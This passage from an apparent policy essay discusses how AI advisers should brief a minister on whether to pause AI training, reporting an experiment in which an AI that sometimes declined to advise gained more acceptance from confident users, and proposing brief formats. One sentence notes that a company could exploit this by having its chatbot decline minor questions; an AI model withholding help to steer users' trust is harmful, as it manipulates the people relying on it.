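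One group got AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the four decisions from 3 to 6. The second group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers had chosen those two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the person's first choice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
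|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's option: people who rated their own financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Switched to the AI's option: everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of the silences differed significantly between more and less confident people, although the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. The effect did not differ in this way with how well people chose before seeing advice, so it depended on how skilled they believed they were.

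Withholding some advice seems to have stopped people from taking the AI's advice less often over time. When the AI always advised, confident people whose first choice was wrong took its advice 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. When it sometimes declined to advise, the figure rose from 61 to 67 per cent. A minister who gets a verdict on everything may likewise start to ignore the verdicts.

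Wolczynski and colleagues think the silences spared confident people the effort of comparing the AI's view with their own, and these people did report less mental strain. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it did people no harm. But advice on training pauses may be wrong, and a minister who trusts her own judgment might accept more of it if the AI had declined a few earlier questions. A company could exploit this by having its chatbot decline minor questions.

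A bare refusal also favours whatever happens by default. If the AI says only "No advice available" about the pause decision and the minister runs out of time, training continues. She may also ask a less careful chatbot. The AI would be more useful if it declined only the judgment that is hers to make: "I can't tell you how bad a disaster would be. If it is more than nine times as bad as the pause, the pause is better."

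### Three mixed formats for the pause decision

Three mixed formats can give a leader a clear answer and still leave them some of the judging. The numbers from the map of cruxes illustrate each one. The chance of a disaster, p, is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. A pause causes a loss of 10 units and halves p, a disaster causes a loss of 100, and audits cause no loss and do not change p.

The minister can commit to her own view before she sees any advice. She writes a private note:

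> Chance of a disaster if training continues: 15 per cent. I would order a pause above 20 per cent, so I choose audits.

The AI then gives its evidence, followed by its recommendation:

> Order the pause. I put the chance at 22.5 per cent, because I gave more weight than you did to the agents' break-ins.

This takes her a few minutes and shows that they disagree about p but not about the threshold. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which can make people reject good advice. It also does not guarantee that she will stick to her own view when that view is sound. Everyone in the abstention experiment chose before seeing advice, yet the less confident people switched to the AI's option about 70 per cent of the time.

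Alternatively, the AI can give its verdict first, along with the conditions on which it depends:

- Recommendation: order the six-month pause.
- Confidence: low. There is an even chance that audits would be the better choice.
- Value premise: a disaster is ten times as bad as the pause. Below about nine times, choose audits.
- What would reverse this: evidence that audits would cut the risk by more than 6 per cent.

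The AI recommends a pause, even though that is only as likely as not to be the better option, because a mistaken pause would lose 7.5 units and mistakenly choosing audits would lose 10. "Confidence" could mean either how likely the option is to be better or how good the evidence is, so the AI should say which it means. To prevent a similar confusion, Directive 203 bars analysts from stating how likely an event is and how confident they are in the same sentence.

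The line on what would reverse the advice may be the most useful. Many people would expect inspectors with legal powers to cut the risk by at least 6 per cent, so a minister who reads that line has a good reason not to sign yet. Without it, "order the pause" would look like a firm conclusion.

The AI can also put a one-line answer on top of a layered brief, so that the minister can stop reading at any point:

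- One line: "Order the pause if a disaster would be more than nine times as bad; otherwise choose audits."
- Half a page: every option, including the present rules, with its costs and effects at equal length.
- Two pages: the cruxes, with the evidence on each side.
- Annex: the calculations, the sources, and the full conversation with the AI, including the questions.

Busy people often read only the top line, so its wording matters most. This one leaves the value judgment to her but omits the forecasts it relies on, so she can't tell from that line if the AI has p wrong.

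For the pause decision, the best combination is probably the recommendation and its conditions, placed on top of the layered brief. Before she sees either, the minister should say how many six-month pauses she would accept to avoid one disaster. Her answer also shows how much she needs to read. If she says 40 or 4, learning p wouldn't change her choice, so she can stop near the top. If she says 9 or 10, she should read the two pages on the cruxes, because small changes in the facts would change the right choice.

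This might take her five minutes when the choice is clear and half an hour when it is close. Writing down her own full view first would be a stronger check on the AI, and is worth the extra time when a decision is hard to reverse. In an emergency she can use just the recommendation and its conditions, and for routine decisions the recommendation alone may be enough if the adviser has a good track record. Nobody seems to have tested this mix on leaders.

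### What the staff have to understand

Even with a good brief, the minister won't fully understand AI training, and she doesn't need to if her officials do. She has to make the value judgment and explain in her own words what she chose and what would change her mind. Her officials have to know the reasons for the estimate of p, and what to advise if the companies make a new offer while the AI is unavailable.

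This only works if the staff do the reading. The Korea Times reports that a summary of an amendment to an American defence bill accidentally included text that Claude had generated. The congresswoman responsible, Anna Paulina Luna, defended her staff's use of AI. Raskin and Garcia's letter cites a more serious case from CNN, in which the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. As the military prepared to intercept the ship, officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. A leader who read only the report's main message could not have noticed the error, so someone other than the author has to check the sources.

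A leader who questions a chatbot directly, as Trump reportedly did with the chatbot's owner in the room, bypasses their staff. If the minister does this, she should give the whole conversation to an official, who can put the opposite question to another company's model and check the facts before she acts. A neutral custodian, like the one George wanted for debates, could be responsible for this process and for wording the top line.

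Before the leader signs, the official responsible for the brief should spend five minutes explaining the choice to her without the AI or notes. She can ask why audits would cut the risk by less than 6 per cent, or what the companies would do during a pause. An official who can only repeat the brief hasn't understood it, and the leader should ask for someone who has.
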